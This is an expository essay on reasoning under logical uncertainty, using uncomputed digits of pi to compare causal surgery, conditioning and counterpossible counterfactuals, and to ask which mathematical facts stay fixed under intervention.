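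This does not justify giving a probability of a tenth to the quadrillionth decimal digit being a 7, because that is a single digit which a large enough computer could calculate. A modeller has to rely on a simpler argument, which Garrabrant and colleagues find in a 1967 paper by the statistician L. J. Savage. Without more specific information, a reasoner should give a claim the probability that matches how often similar claims are true. About a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s, and nobody has a quick way of guessing the next digit, so any other probability would be hard to defend.

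That argument might seem to require the conjecture that pi is a normal number. According to Science News, Émile Borel introduced normal numbers in 1909 as those in which all digit sequences of the same length occur equally often. In the long run, a tenth of such a number's digits are 7s, and a hundredth of its pairs of neighbouring digits are 77. Mathematicians expect pi to be normal, but as Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?* explains, they can't even rule out that the digit 5 stops appearing after the quadrillionth place.

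No proof of normality seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but statements like this now go out of date quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

The numerical evidence is consistent with normality, although no finite number of digits can prove a claim about the infinite expansion. De Morgan was struck by the 44 sevens in Shanks's digits, but the counts for all ten digits, which Samora lists, are unremarkable overall. Their chi-squared statistic, which measures how far counts depart from their expected values, is about 7.3, compared with an average of 9 for random digits. In 2016 Peter Trueb tested 22.4 trillion decimal digits and found that sequences of up to three digits appeared about as often as normality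 predicts, according to a passage quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz.

Normality is neither necessary nor sufficient for the logical-induction result. The Ackermann digits are so sparse that changing every one of them to a 7 would leave all of pi's long-run frequencies the same, so pi could be normal while these digits followed an obvious pattern. Conversely, pi could fail to be normal because some pairs of neighbouring digits were slightly too common, while the Ackermann digits remained unpredictable. The proposals of Garber, Hacking, Gaifman and Hintikka don't need normality either, because they allow a probability of a tenth without requiring it. The claim that a reasoner who gives every digit of pi a tenth chance of being a 7 will be right on average in the long run does depend on normality, but only on the part that concerns single digits.

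The digits of a normal number can still be easy to predict. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, consists of the whole numbers written one after another, and it is normal in base 10. Finding its quadrillionth digit takes only a few lines of arithmetic. It is the third digit of 72,222,222,222,222, which is 2. A reasoner who knew how the number was built, and still gave each possible digit a probability of one tenth, would be ignoring something easy to work out. For pi, the important question is whether the reasoner has any such shortcut.

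### Uncertainty without randomness

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, praise logical inductors for avoiding "the fallacy of treating the outputs of deterministic computations as random events". They write that earlier models of bounded reasoners tend to assume that the reasoner confuses uncertainty with randomness, and they cite work by Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman, who wrote *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013). They also quote a 1991 book in which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald admit to treating computations "as if they were stochastic experiments" and accept that their results therefore have only a heuristic basis. If this is always a fallacy, it is also a fallacy to put a probability distribution on U_D in the causal model.

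An example from Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) shows what the charge might mean. A player receives a number and has to report whether it is prime. A right answer is worth 2 and a wrong one −1000, but the player can decline to answer and receive 1. Thinking for two units of time or longer costs 2, and testing any of the numbers that might come up takes at least that long. A player who runs the test therefore ends up with 2 − 2 = 0, which is worse than declining. Guessing is better than declining only if the probability p of being right satisfies

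2p − 1000(1 − p) > 1

which means that p must be above 1001/1002, or about 99.9 per cent. Without near-certainty, the player should decline.

In this game, p comes from a distribution over the numbers that the player might receive. That is sound if the number really is drawn at random, but it leaves no room for doubt about a number once the player has it. As Halpern and Pass observe, the best machine for one particular number does no computation and just outputs the right answer. They model uncertainty about running times in a similar way, by letting the cost of a computation depend on a state of nature. Both approaches replace ignorance about a calculation with chance about something else, and here Critch and Krueger have a point. The frequency of primes in a game's distribution is little help in deciding whether to trust a hunch about one 500-digit number, unless that number is typical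 of the distribution.

In its broadest form, though, the charge would also apply to logical inductors, since they give probabilities of about 10 per cent to digits that are already determined. Critch and Krueger complain that later models still "prescribe that the agent should model the outputs of unfinished computations using probability", which is what logical inductors do. The mistake must therefore be narrower than assigning a probability to a calculation.

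In Yudkowsky's bets on the two calculators, the traveller gave each product a probability of 50 per cent, with or without the node O_P. Only the traveller without the node would have bought the bet that could not win, because that traveller treated the two screens as separate coin tosses. The seller of that bet doesn't need to know the product, only that both machines are doing the same multiplication, which the traveller also knows. Buying the bet is therefore a mistake even by Hacking's lenient standard, which accepts the 50 per cent.

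So the error is to give calculations properties that only coin tosses have. Repeated tosses are independent, so a second toss may differ from the first, but a second run of a reliable program will give the same answer. Running the program three times and taking the majority answer would waste money. A reasoner can also work out the product of two numbers by thinking, but not how a coin landed. If it treated the product as irreducibly random, it would have no reason to do the multiplication, however much money was at stake.

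Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which these differences become very large. They arrange sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own extremely distant digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence 50 per cent, and a logical inductor eventually does so, if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem. Suppose the digit for the tenth block is even. The reasoner will have given 50 per cent to a billion true sentences in a row. If the sentences were separate coin tosses, this would be overwhelming evidence that the probabilities were wrong. But they all depend on one digit, so together they give no more evidence than a single toss.

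A causal model of the block would have one root node for the digit, with a billion arrows leading out of it. The background term U_D may have the same distribution as a fair ten-sided die, but the modeller must use it only once, however many machines print the digit, and must replace the distribution with the answer when somebody computes it. Under those conditions, assigning a probability of one tenth to each value describes what the reasoner doesn't know, without claiming that chance produced the digit.

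## Intervening on one uncomputed fact

As long as the reasoner has no evidence about the quadrillionth digit of pi, setting the root D to 7 by surgery gives the same probabilities as conditioning on D = 7.

### Why surgery and conditioning agree at a root

Take a causal model without loops, with variables V₁, …, V_n, and let v be one complete assignment of values to them. If the background terms are independent, the probability of v is a product with one factor for each variable:

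P(v) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(v_n | pa_n)

Here pa_j stands for the values that v gives to the parents, or direct causes, of V_j. In the pavement model, for example, the probability of rain, no sprinkler and a wet pavement is 1/5 × 1/2 × 1, or 1/10.

The intervention do(X = x) removes the equation for X, so it also removes X's factor from the product. The other factors stay as they were. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) writes out this rule, which goes by the name of truncated factorization. For every v in which X has the value x, and as long as the missing factor isn't zero, we can get the shortened product by dividing:

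P(v | do(X = x)) = P(v) ÷ P(x | pa_X)

Assignments that give X any other value get a probability of zero. Now suppose X is a root. It has no parents, so P(x | pa_X) is simply P(x), and

P(v | do(X = x)) = P(v) ÷ P(x) = P(v | X = x)

The last step follows from the definition of conditional probability, because v already includes X = x. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) states the same result as a corollary of truncated factorization.

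For a variable with parents, intervening divides the joint probability by the variable's probability given its parents, while conditioning divides it by the variable's overall probability. The joint probability of rain, no sprinkler and a wet pavement is 1/10. If someone hoses the pavement, this is divided by 1, because rain always wets the pavement, and stays at 1/10. If someone sees that the pavement is wet, it is divided by 3/5, the overall probability of a wet pavement, and rises to 1/6.

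This proof depends entirely on the independence assumptions. Suppose a lecturer has looked up the digit D and writes the question on a red card if it is a 7 and on a white card otherwise. A modeller might mistakenly treat the digit and the colour as two separate roots with correlated background terms. Conditioning on D = 7 then makes the card certainly red, but surgery that sets D to 7 leaves the probability of red at one tenth. Adding an arrow from D to the colour corrects the model, and the two operations agree again.

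The division also requires P(x) to be greater than zero, but surgery does not. A reasoner that had already computed that D is 3 could still put 7 into the equations for the printout and the payout, although it could no longer condition on D being 7. It would also have to consider whether D still belonged in the model as a root.

### Changing the background term instead

The reasoner could set U_D to 7 and leave every equation in place, instead of deleting D = U_D. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) allow interventions on exogenous variables for some results, but admit in a footnote that this is "conceptually somewhat inconsistent", though technically convenient.

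Vandenburgh's theory of counterfactuals, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, relies entirely on this alternative. Its "exogenous interventions" change only background values, never equations. The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" holds if C is true after each of the smallest sets of background changes that make A true.

Vandenburgh illustrates the difference with a firing squad. A court decides whether to order an execution, a captain signals if it does, and two marksmen fire if the captain signals. Suppose the court gave no order and nobody fired. If the first marksman had fired, would the captain have signalled? Pearl's surgery replaces the marksman's equation and doesn't affect the captain, so the answer is no. The answer is yes on Vandenburgh's account, because the court's decision is the only background value that can change, and the marksman fires only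 if the court gives the order. Philosophers call this backtracking, since the reasoning goes from an effect to its cause. Vandenburgh's answer depends on which background terms the model includes. If the modeller adds one for the marksman firing without a signal, there are two smallest changes that make him fire, one to this new term and one to the court's decision. The captain signals only if the court's decision changes, so it is no longer true that the captain would have signalled.

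Surgery and Vandenburgh's method cannot disagree about changes to the root D, because only one background change makes the digit a 7, and the rest of the model responds to it exactly as it would to surgery. They can disagree about changes to an effect of D, such as a printout. Suppose a machine has printed a 3, and we ask what the digit would have been if the machine had printed a 7. Surgery on the printout leaves the digit at 3. If the model has no term for faults, Vandenburgh's method has to change U_D, and the digit would have been 7. With a fault term, either a different digit or a fault could explain the printed 7, so we can't conclude that the digit would have been 7 or that it would still have been 3. Vandenburgh also describes a stricter rule, adapted from work by Hiddleston, which prefers changes that disturb as little as possible outside the antecedent and its effects. This rule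 selects the fault, so the digit stays at 3.

Backtracking can lead to bad decisions. Vandenburgh describes a central banker who notices that interest rates usually fall under certain economic conditions and expects to bring about those conditions by cutting rates. Someone who controlled the printer might likewise expect to change a digit of pi by typing a 7. To prevent this mistake, Vandenburgh adds a background term that is normally off and overrides the variable's equation when switched on. For the printout, the term might represent somebody taping a 7 over the display. With enough such terms, exogenous interventions reproduce many of the results of Pearl's surgery.

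### When a checker has already reported

Evidence about the digit separates surgery from conditioning even at a root. Suppose a checker computes the digit and errs once in a million runs, and that when it errs, the nine wrong digits are equally likely. We can write its report as

R = the last digit of D + E

where the background term E is 0 in a correct run. Each value of E from 1 to 9 has a probability of 1 in 9 million. Before the checker runs, conditioning on D = 7 and setting D to 7 both give a probability of 0.999999 that it will report a 7.

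The checker then reports a 3. The probability that the digit is really a 7 falls to

P(D = 7 | R = 3) = (1/10 × 1/9,000,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/9,000,000

or about 1.1 in ten million. If we now condition on D = 7 as well, the only possible value of E is 6, because 7 + 6 = 13. The checker must have failed.

The three-step recipe for counterfactuals gives a different result:

- Abduction: having seen the 3, we update E. Its probability of being 0 is still 0.999999, because every report was equally likely beforehand and a 3 is no sign of a fault.
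- Action: we replace D = U_D with D = 7.
- Prediction: the checker reports the last digit of 7 + E, which is 7 with a probability of 0.999999.

So if the digit is 7, the checker failed, but if the digit had been 7, the checker would almost certainly have reported 7. These statements are compatible. The first is relevant to deciding whether to run a second check, and the second to determining whether the checker's reports depend on the digit at all.

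The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it requires D and E to be independent, and they no longer are once we know from the report that R is 3. Each value of D then goes with exactly one value of E, so conditioning on D = 7 determines E. The action step removes this dependence, so E keeps the probabilities it had after abduction.

It also matters whether the evidence comes before or after the surgery. If we set D to 7 and then observe a 3, the checker must have failed, just as with conditioning. A lemma in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) shows that setting a variable and then observing evidence is equivalent to conditioning on both, provided that the evidence includes all the variable's parents. D meets this condition automatically because it is a root and has no parents. A companion lemma for causal models with background terms also excludes evidence about the variable's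 descendants, so it does not cover the checker's report, which is a descendant of D.

The recipe needs an equation for R, not just a table of error rates. Galhotra and Halpern credit Beckers with showing that the recipe gives wrong answers when applied to such tables. For example, the probability that the checker reported a 3, given that it did, should be 1. With only a table, abduction updates the digit but prediction redraws the checker's error, giving about 0.999998.

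Some questions do call for a fresh draw. Suppose the log records a power cut that made the probability of a fault 1/2. If we ask what the checker would have reported in that same run had the digit been 7, the probability that it would have reported a 7 is 1/2. If we ask about a run on an ordinary day, the probability is 0.999999. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, point out that Pearl's models fix this choice by definition, because the actual and imagined worlds share all their background values. Their framework lets the worlds share all, some or none of them. They also distinguish a student who is "forced to attend" a class from one who is "observed to attend", since observed attendance might be evidence of diligence. For a root like D, forcing a 7 and observing a 7 in the imagined world give the same result, as long as the other background terms carry over unchanged.

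### A consistent model of an impossible situation

Surgery on an uncomputed fact is coherent in the sense that none of these calculations leads to a contradiction. In a model without loops, every setting of the background terms gives exactly one solution, which we can find by working through the variables in order. This remains true after we replace D = U_D with D = 7, and the probabilities of the solutions still add up to 1, whatever the digit really is.

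But if the digit is really 3, the setting U_D = 7 describes an impossible situation, as do eight of the others. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this difficulty by supposing that a deterministic algorithm outputs something other than what it does. This raises the questions of which laws of logic would be violated and how the violation would affect other statements. In the causal model, D = 7 violates no law, because no equation connects D to the definition of pi.

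Suppose the modeller added such an equation, computing D from the arctangents that Shanks's contemporaries used. Surgery would delete that equation and set D to 7, even though the arctangents imply 3. Anyone who knew the formula could see the conflict, but the remaining equations would still have a solution. If the modeller also required the formula to hold after surgery, there would be no solution. The model is therefore inconsistent only when we combine it with the arithmetic it leaves out.

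Some philosophers deliberately use structural equations this way. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, model "impossible perturbations to mathematics" to explain how a mathematical fact can help account for a physical one. A critic replies, in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, that their example from number theory changes the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. A similar objection applies to pi. Replacing the 3 with a 7 and keeping the other digits gives a slightly larger number, which isn't the ratio of any circle's circumference to its diameter. The model can still describe what a printer and a bettor would do, but not what pi would be like.

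### Whether such counterfactuals can be false

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Timothy Williamson holds that all counterpossibles are true. If he is right and the digit is 3, it is true that if the digit had been 7, the checker would have reported a 7, and also true that if the digit had been 7, it would have reported a 4.

Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* sets out the main argument in detail. On the standard account of counterfactuals, the truth of "if A were so, B would be so" depends on which possible worlds make A true and whether B is true in them. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the choice of B makes no difference, and every counterfactual that begins with A has the same truth value. One of them, "if A were so, A would be so", is surely true, so they all are. Williamson also defends an argument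 from the philosopher David Lewis for the case where A is a contradiction. A contradiction logically implies everything, and we ordinarily accept whatever follows logically from a supposition.

Many counterpossibles still seem false. One of Williamson's examples is "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3." We think of the rule that two consecutive numbers can't both be multiples of 3, and reject the sentence. But 288 is a multiple of 3. If 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would also be a multiple of 3, and so would 290. Williamson thinks we usually judge a counterfactual by supposing its antecedent and seeing whether we accept its consequent. When the antecedent is impossible, we can derive contradictory conclusions from it, and we accept whichever we reach first and reject the other.

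A reasoner can conclude in one step from "the digit is 7" that a working checker reports a 7. To reach a contradiction, it would have to compute a quadrillion digits of pi or find a shortcut that nobody knows. On Williamson's view, the reasoner's preference for the first conclusion reflects its computing power and is no evidence of how things would have been.

This need not be a problem for a modeller who only wants to represent what the reasoner doesn't know. Williamson is mainly concerned with objective readings of counterfactuals and sets aside epistemic ones, which depend on what someone knows. He does argue that no conditional probability can make sense of a contradictory antecedent, but he assumes that the antecedent is true nowhere in the probability space. In the reasoner's model, D = 7 is true in a tenth of the space. However, an epistemic reading may not account for all our judgements.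 Dohrn, in *Are Counterpossibles Epistemic?*, argues that some counterpossibles seem false even when we clearly intend the objective reading.

Some evidence suggests that scientists treat counterpossibles as informative. *Counterpossibles in science* reports an experiment in which 86 biologists read two counterfactual versions of a well-known biological model, each with an antecedent that many philosophers would consider impossible. They consistently judged one true and the other false, and explained their answers by the mathematical relation between antecedent and consequent. The result shows how the biologists reason, but Williamson's theory of a fallible habit could also explain it. *The counterpossibles of science* adds that such cases count against his view only if the scientists' reasoning is clearly counterfactual and the antecedent really is impossible.

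Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, reject the view that all counterpossibles are true. They add impossible worlds to the standard account, so a counterpossible is false if its consequent fails in the relevant impossible worlds. The drawback is that a supposition no longer brings all its logical consequences with it. They readily accept this, because they don't think that if 2 both were and were not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining.

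Williamson explains why some counterpossibles seem false by saying that we reject one of two contradictory conclusions after accepting the other. But if we always did this, we couldn't accept both "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining", and both seem true. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, suggests that we reject inconsistent pairs only when the supposition is itself consistent. This fits the rain example and is compatible with the view that all counterpossibles are true. The proposal is less helpful to a bounded reasoner, which can't tell whether "the digit is 7" is consistent without computing the digit.

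In the example from this debate that most resembles the checker, a person answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. It seems obvious that the answer would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson replies that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps like this lead to 0 = 1, so someone with 0 right answers would have 1. Berto and colleagues object that these steps rely on the usual rules for adding and subtracting, which the supposition has already broken. They think that context determines which facts we hold fixed, and that outside a mathematical proof we have little reason to hold those rules fixed.

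A causal model supports the obvious conclusion that the person would still be wrong. Let the person's answer be the true sum plus an error. The true sum is 12 and the answer was 11, so abduction gives an error of −1. After surgery sets the sum to 13, the person answers 12. The first step of Williamson's chain doesn't follow in this model, because no equation connects 5 + 7 to 5 + 6. A modeller who added one would have to decide whether to keep it after the surgery.

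## Choosing which facts stay fixed when another is changed

An equation between mathematical facts has no built-in direction, so a modeller who keeps every equation must still choose which facts stay fixed when another is changed. For example, let A be 1 if the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is odd and 0 if it is even. Let B be the same for √2, and let C be 1 if exactly one of the two digits is odd and 0 otherwise. Then C = A xor B, where xor ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match.

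Suppose somebody computes both digits and announces that they are even, so A, B and C are all 0. The reasoner can still ask what would have followed if A had been 1, since surgery doesn't require A = 1 to have a positive probability. If B stays at 0, A and B now differ, so C becomes 1. If C stays at 0, A and B have to match, so B becomes 1, which changes a digit of √2 as well.

The equation C = A xor B is equivalent to B = A xor C and to A = B xor C. It allows the four combinations with an even number of 1s, and in each of them any two bits determine the third. A modeller can therefore make any two bits the roots and compute the third from them. This choice is the model's factorization, and do(A = 1) has a different result under each one:

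| Roots | Equation for the third bit | Result of do(A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C = A xor B | B = 0, C = 1 |
| A and C | B = A xor C | B = 1, C = 0 |
| B and C | A = B xor C | B = 0, C = 0 |

When B and C are the roots, surgery on A deletes the only equation that connects the bits. The model then contains an odd digit, an even digit and a value of C that means they match. Vandenburgh's method, which changes background terms and keeps the equations, could make A equal 1 by changing either B or C, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that exactly one of B and C would have been 1.

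### Thin and thick counterfactuals

The 2018 forum post *counterfactuals thick and thin* introduces the problem with a coin. Someone guesses heads, and the coin lands tails. How would it have landed if the guess had been tails? We can assume, as one commenter suggests, that the coin had already landed when the person guessed. The obvious answer is that it would still have landed tails. But let X be whether the guess and the coin differ. If we change the guess and hold X fixed, the coin would have landed heads.

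That answer is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. With a fair coin, X is independent of the guess, just as the coin is. We reject the answer because we know how coins and guesses work. For mathematical facts, a reasoner with a logical inductor has only a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of values but gives no reason to hold C fixed rather than A xor C.

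The post calls a counterfactual "thin" if it merely has to fit the joint distribution. In the simplest case, A and C are independent and every value of C is equally likely. A thin counterfactual then assigns to each value a of A a permutation φ(a), which is a way of reshuffling the values of C. If we observed A = a and C = c, then had A been a′, C would have been

φ(a′)(φ(a)⁻¹(c))

We undo the shuffle for a to get the quantity we are holding fixed, then apply the shuffle for a′. To get the silly answer about the coin, let φ(heads) swap heads and tails and let φ(tails) leave them alone. The guess was heads and the coin landed tails, so undoing the swap gives heads, and φ(tails) leaves it as heads. If neither shuffle changes anything, the coin stays tails.

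The number of thin counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of values each variable can take. Take two distant digits of pi that the reasoner considers independent, with each value equally likely. The first is 3, and we ask what the second would have been if the first had been 7. We could leave the second digit alone, raise it by 4 to preserve the difference between them, or lower it by 4 to preserve their sum, keeping only the last digit of the result. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to match the second digit's old values one-to-one with its new ones, and all of them fit the reasoner's probabilities exactly.

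The post also gives more general definitions, which replace the shuffles with a background variable Z that is independent of A and represents whatever we hold fixed. These definitions allow unequal probabilities, and the most general one also allows some randomness to remain once A and Z are known. It covers both examples from the start of the discussion of counterfactuals, the hidden switch and the half-random copier, which produced the same statistics.

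A "thick" notion selects one thin counterfactual as better than the others. Pearl's theory is thick because the modeller has to supply arrows and equations as well as probabilities. According to the post, nobody had formalized a thick notion for logical uncertainty as of 2018, and a commenter added that attempts to find something like causality in logic had produced nothing useful. The earlier *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* left open whether questions about the logical effects of a contradictory supposition are even meaningful. Park and colleagues argue that a formal theory of counterfactuals doesn't need interventions at all. Their argument makes thin counterfactuals legitimate mathematical objects, but it doesn't determine which one a reasoner should use.

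Physical variables have the same problem, as *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* shows with a table of probabilities for rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement and a slippery one. A textbook procedure adds the variables to a graph one at a time and draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. Starting with rain produces a graph that looks sensible, but starting with the wet pavement produces one with an arrow from wetness to rain. Both graphs represent the same joint distribution and differ only in what they predict about interventions. The second graph implies that keeping the pavement dry with a tarpaulin would make rain much less likely. Putting up a tarpaulin would test that prediction, but logical facts don't allow this kind of experiment, because nobody can change a digit of pi to see what happens to √2.

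### Whether probabilities can break the tie

Without experiments, the reasoner can't use its probabilities for even and odd digits to choose one pair of roots over another. Suppose A and B are independent and each is 1 with probability 1/2. If A is 0, C equals B, and if A is 1, C is the opposite of B. Either way, C is 1 with probability 1/2, so learning A doesn't change the probability that C is 1. The same holds for B and C. *Contrasting with Symile* (2024) proves this pairwise independence for two fair bits and their xor. Any pair can therefore serve as roots without violating the Markov condition.

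Methods that infer a causal graph from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the arrows imply it. The graph with arrows from A and B to C violates this assumption, because A is independent of C despite having an arrow to it. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) describes xor as probably the most familiar violation. Tests on pairs of bits find no dependence. Examining all three together, as *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) proposes, reveals the dependence but can't show which bit is the effect, because the four possible combinations each have probability 1/4 and relabelling the bits leaves this distribution unchanged.

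Other exact relationships also cause problems. Suppose a slightly unreliable machine prints C. Once we know A and B, learning C gives us no more information about the printout, even though the arrow to the printout comes directly from C. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind to show that when some variables are functions of others, generally no graph satisfies both faithfulness and the Markov condition. The paper mentions mathematical relationships and computer programs among the cases affected.

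Unequal probabilities give the reasoner more to work with. Keep the same two digits but ask different questions about them. Let A be 1 if pi's digit is 7, 8 or 9, let B be 1 if √2's digit is 7, and let C again be A xor B. If the reasoner treats the digits as independent and each value as equally likely, then P(A = 1) = 0.3 and P(B = 1) = 0.1, and the combinations have these probabilities:

| A | B | C | Probability |
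|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

Now C depends on each of the other bits. P(C = 1 | A) is 0.1 when A is 0 and 0.9 when A is 1. P(C = 1 | B) is 0.3 when B is 0 and 0.7 when B is 1. Only A and B are independent of each other, so only they can be the two roots. If all three bits are 0 and we set A to 1, B stays at 0 and C becomes 1. This works only if neither A nor B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If A were fair and B were not, B and C would also be independent, and the modeller could choose either pair as the roots.

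Some causal discovery methods rely on the same effect. *Discovering causal structures in binary exclusive-or skew acyclic models* (2012) introduced models in which each variable is a function of earlier variables, xored with a noise bit. *Causal Discovery in a Binary Exclusive-or Skew Acyclic Model* (2014) calls it an essential assumption that no noise bit has a probability of 0 or 0.5 of being 1. An exact xor has a noise probability of 0, so these methods' guarantees don't strictly cover C, but the calculation above doesn't depend on them.

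The calculation assumes that the model has exactly two roots and that the third bit has no background term of its own. A modeller could instead make A a root, draw an arrow from A to C, give C its own background term, and compute B from A and C. This model also fits the probabilities. Richardson, Peters and Halpern (2025), in *Qualitative Mechanism Independence*, define what it means for a distribution to fit a set of independent mechanisms, and note that any distribution over two variables fits a model in which one influences the other. In the alternative model, whether C can stay at 0 when A changes depends on how C's background term works.

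The probabilities still constrain the background term. C is 0 with probability 0.9 when A is 0, and with probability 0.1 when A is 1. If the background term is independent of A, changing A from 0 to 1 must switch C to 1 in most of the cases where C was 0. The probability that C would still have been 0 is therefore at most 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. With fair bits, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

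The remaining ninth matters, as the whole digits show. Let S be the last digit of the sum of pi's digit and √2's digit. Any two of these three numbers determine the third, and every pair is independent, as with fair bits. Suppose pi's digit is 3 and √2's digit is 1, so S is 4 and A, B and C are all 0. If pi's digit had been 7 and S had stayed the same, √2's digit would have been 7, since 7 + 7 = 14. A and B would then be 1, and C would still be 0. Of the nine values of √2's digit that make B = 0, only the value 1 leads to this result, which is the ninth that the probabilities allow. Grouping the digits' values made the probabilities unequal, and once we separate them, we again have to choose what to hold fixed.

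### Two reasoners with different hints

Unequal probabilities can also come from evidence, and then they may reflect the reasoner more than the mathematics. In the example of odd and even digits, suppose Ruth and Tom both start with fair bits. A source that is right 70 per cent of the time then tells Ruth that pi's digit is even, and an unrelated source that is right 90 per cent of the time tells her that √2's digit is even. For her, P(A = 1) = 0.3, P(B = 1) = 0.1, and A and B are independent.

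Tom hears the same hint about pi, but his other source, which is also right 90 per cent of the time, tells him only that the two digits match. For him, P(A = 1) = 0.3, P(C = 1) = 0.1, and A and C are independent. If each of them chooses their only independent pair as roots, Ruth will hold B fixed and Tom will hold C fixed.

Now both hear the announcement that the digits are even. They agree about every digit and every equation. Yet Ruth concludes that if pi's digit had been odd, √2's would still have been even, while Tom concludes that √2's would have been odd too. They disagree only because they learned about different things from their earlier sources.

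If they pool their three hints before the announcement, no pair of bits is independent. Pi's digit is then odd with probability about 8.6 per cent, and √2's digit with probability about 5.4 per cent. Both are odd with probability 4.3 per cent, about nine times what independence would imply. In a better model, each hint is an effect of the fact it concerns, like the checker's report on the digit D. The bits then keep the probabilities they had before any hints, and the three factorizations are tied again.

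Probabilities can rule out a factorization that doesn't match what the reasoner believes, but they are much weaker evidence that one mathematical fact comes before another. The reasoner may also be wrong to treat two facts as independent, as sometimes happens in number theory.

### Taking the direction from proofs

Proofs run from premises to conclusions, and Jon Williamson (not Timothy Williamson, who defends the view that all counterpossibles are true) proposed using this direction for the arrows in a Bayesian network. In *Bayesian Networks for Logical Reasoning* (2001), he draws analogies between causal and logical influence and argues that the same kind of network suits both. He describes mathematics as a "web of beliefs" rather than a list of theorems, because mathematicians work with a good deal of uncertainty when they judge which conjectures are likely to be true and which intermediate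 steps are likely to lead to a proof. The networks can also stay manageable, since standard rules of inference use only a few premises and each conclusion therefore needs only a few arrows.

This is a good reason to use networks for updating beliefs about unproved statements. It is less helpful for deciding what to hold fixed, because a different proof can reverse the arrows. The earlier calculation of 678 × 987 subtracted 678 × 13 = 8,814 from 678,000, so in proof order the arrow goes from the smaller product to the larger one. But someone who already knew that 678 × 987 = 669,186 could subtract that from 678,000 to find 678 × 13, and would draw the arrow the other way. Similarly, a person who learned A and C first would derive B from them.

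Logicians can also build a network from a single proof in more than one way. In *Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning to Support Information Analysis in Uncertain Domains*, Valtorta, Byrnes and Huhns (2007) draw arrows from the parts of a formula to the whole formula. They acknowledge that their approach, unlike Jon Williamson's, does not follow the structure of the proof, but say that it has the advantage of "encoding a correct independence structure".

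One example from Valtorta and colleagues is a proof that a cup contains a brown liquid. The premises are that the cup contains coffee or tea, that coffee is brown, and that tea is brown. A network in proof order has arrows from all three premises to the conclusion, "the liquid is brown". In their network, the conclusion is a root, with arrows to the premises "if it is coffee, it is brown" and "if it is tea, it is brown". Both networks make the conclusion certain once the premises are certain.

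The two networks give different results under surgery. Suppose the cup contains coffee, and we set "the liquid is brown" to false. In proof order, this cuts the conclusion off from its premises, so all the premises remain true. In the other network, "if it is coffee, it is brown" becomes false. The difference shows that accepting a proof doesn't commit anyone to a particular set of interventions. It isn't a defect in Valtorta and colleagues' work, because they designed their network for updating on evidence.

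Yudkowsky has remarked that causal models and logical implications propagate very differently and would be troublesome to unify. For example, hosing the pavement doesn't affect the rain, but if a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. This is because "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P". Surgery on a theorem has to block inference from the conclusion back to the premises, but logic provides no reason to block that direction rather than the forward one.

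### Keeping the simpler fact fixed

A commenter on *counterfactuals thick and thin* suggests ranking sentences by simplicity and keeping the simpler one fixed. In the original example, B is "√2's digit is odd" and C is "exactly one of the two digits is odd". B is simpler, so it stays at 0 when A becomes 1, which is the answer most people would expect.

The same commenter concedes that the ranking is somewhat arbitrary. If a language had a short word for C but none for B, its speakers would have to define B as "A xor C", and C would be the simpler fact. Measuring simplicity by computing time avoids this dependence on vocabulary, and as far as anyone knows, finding C from scratch requires computing both digits. But a reasoner that already knows A needs to compute only one more digit to find either B or C, so both are equally hard for it.

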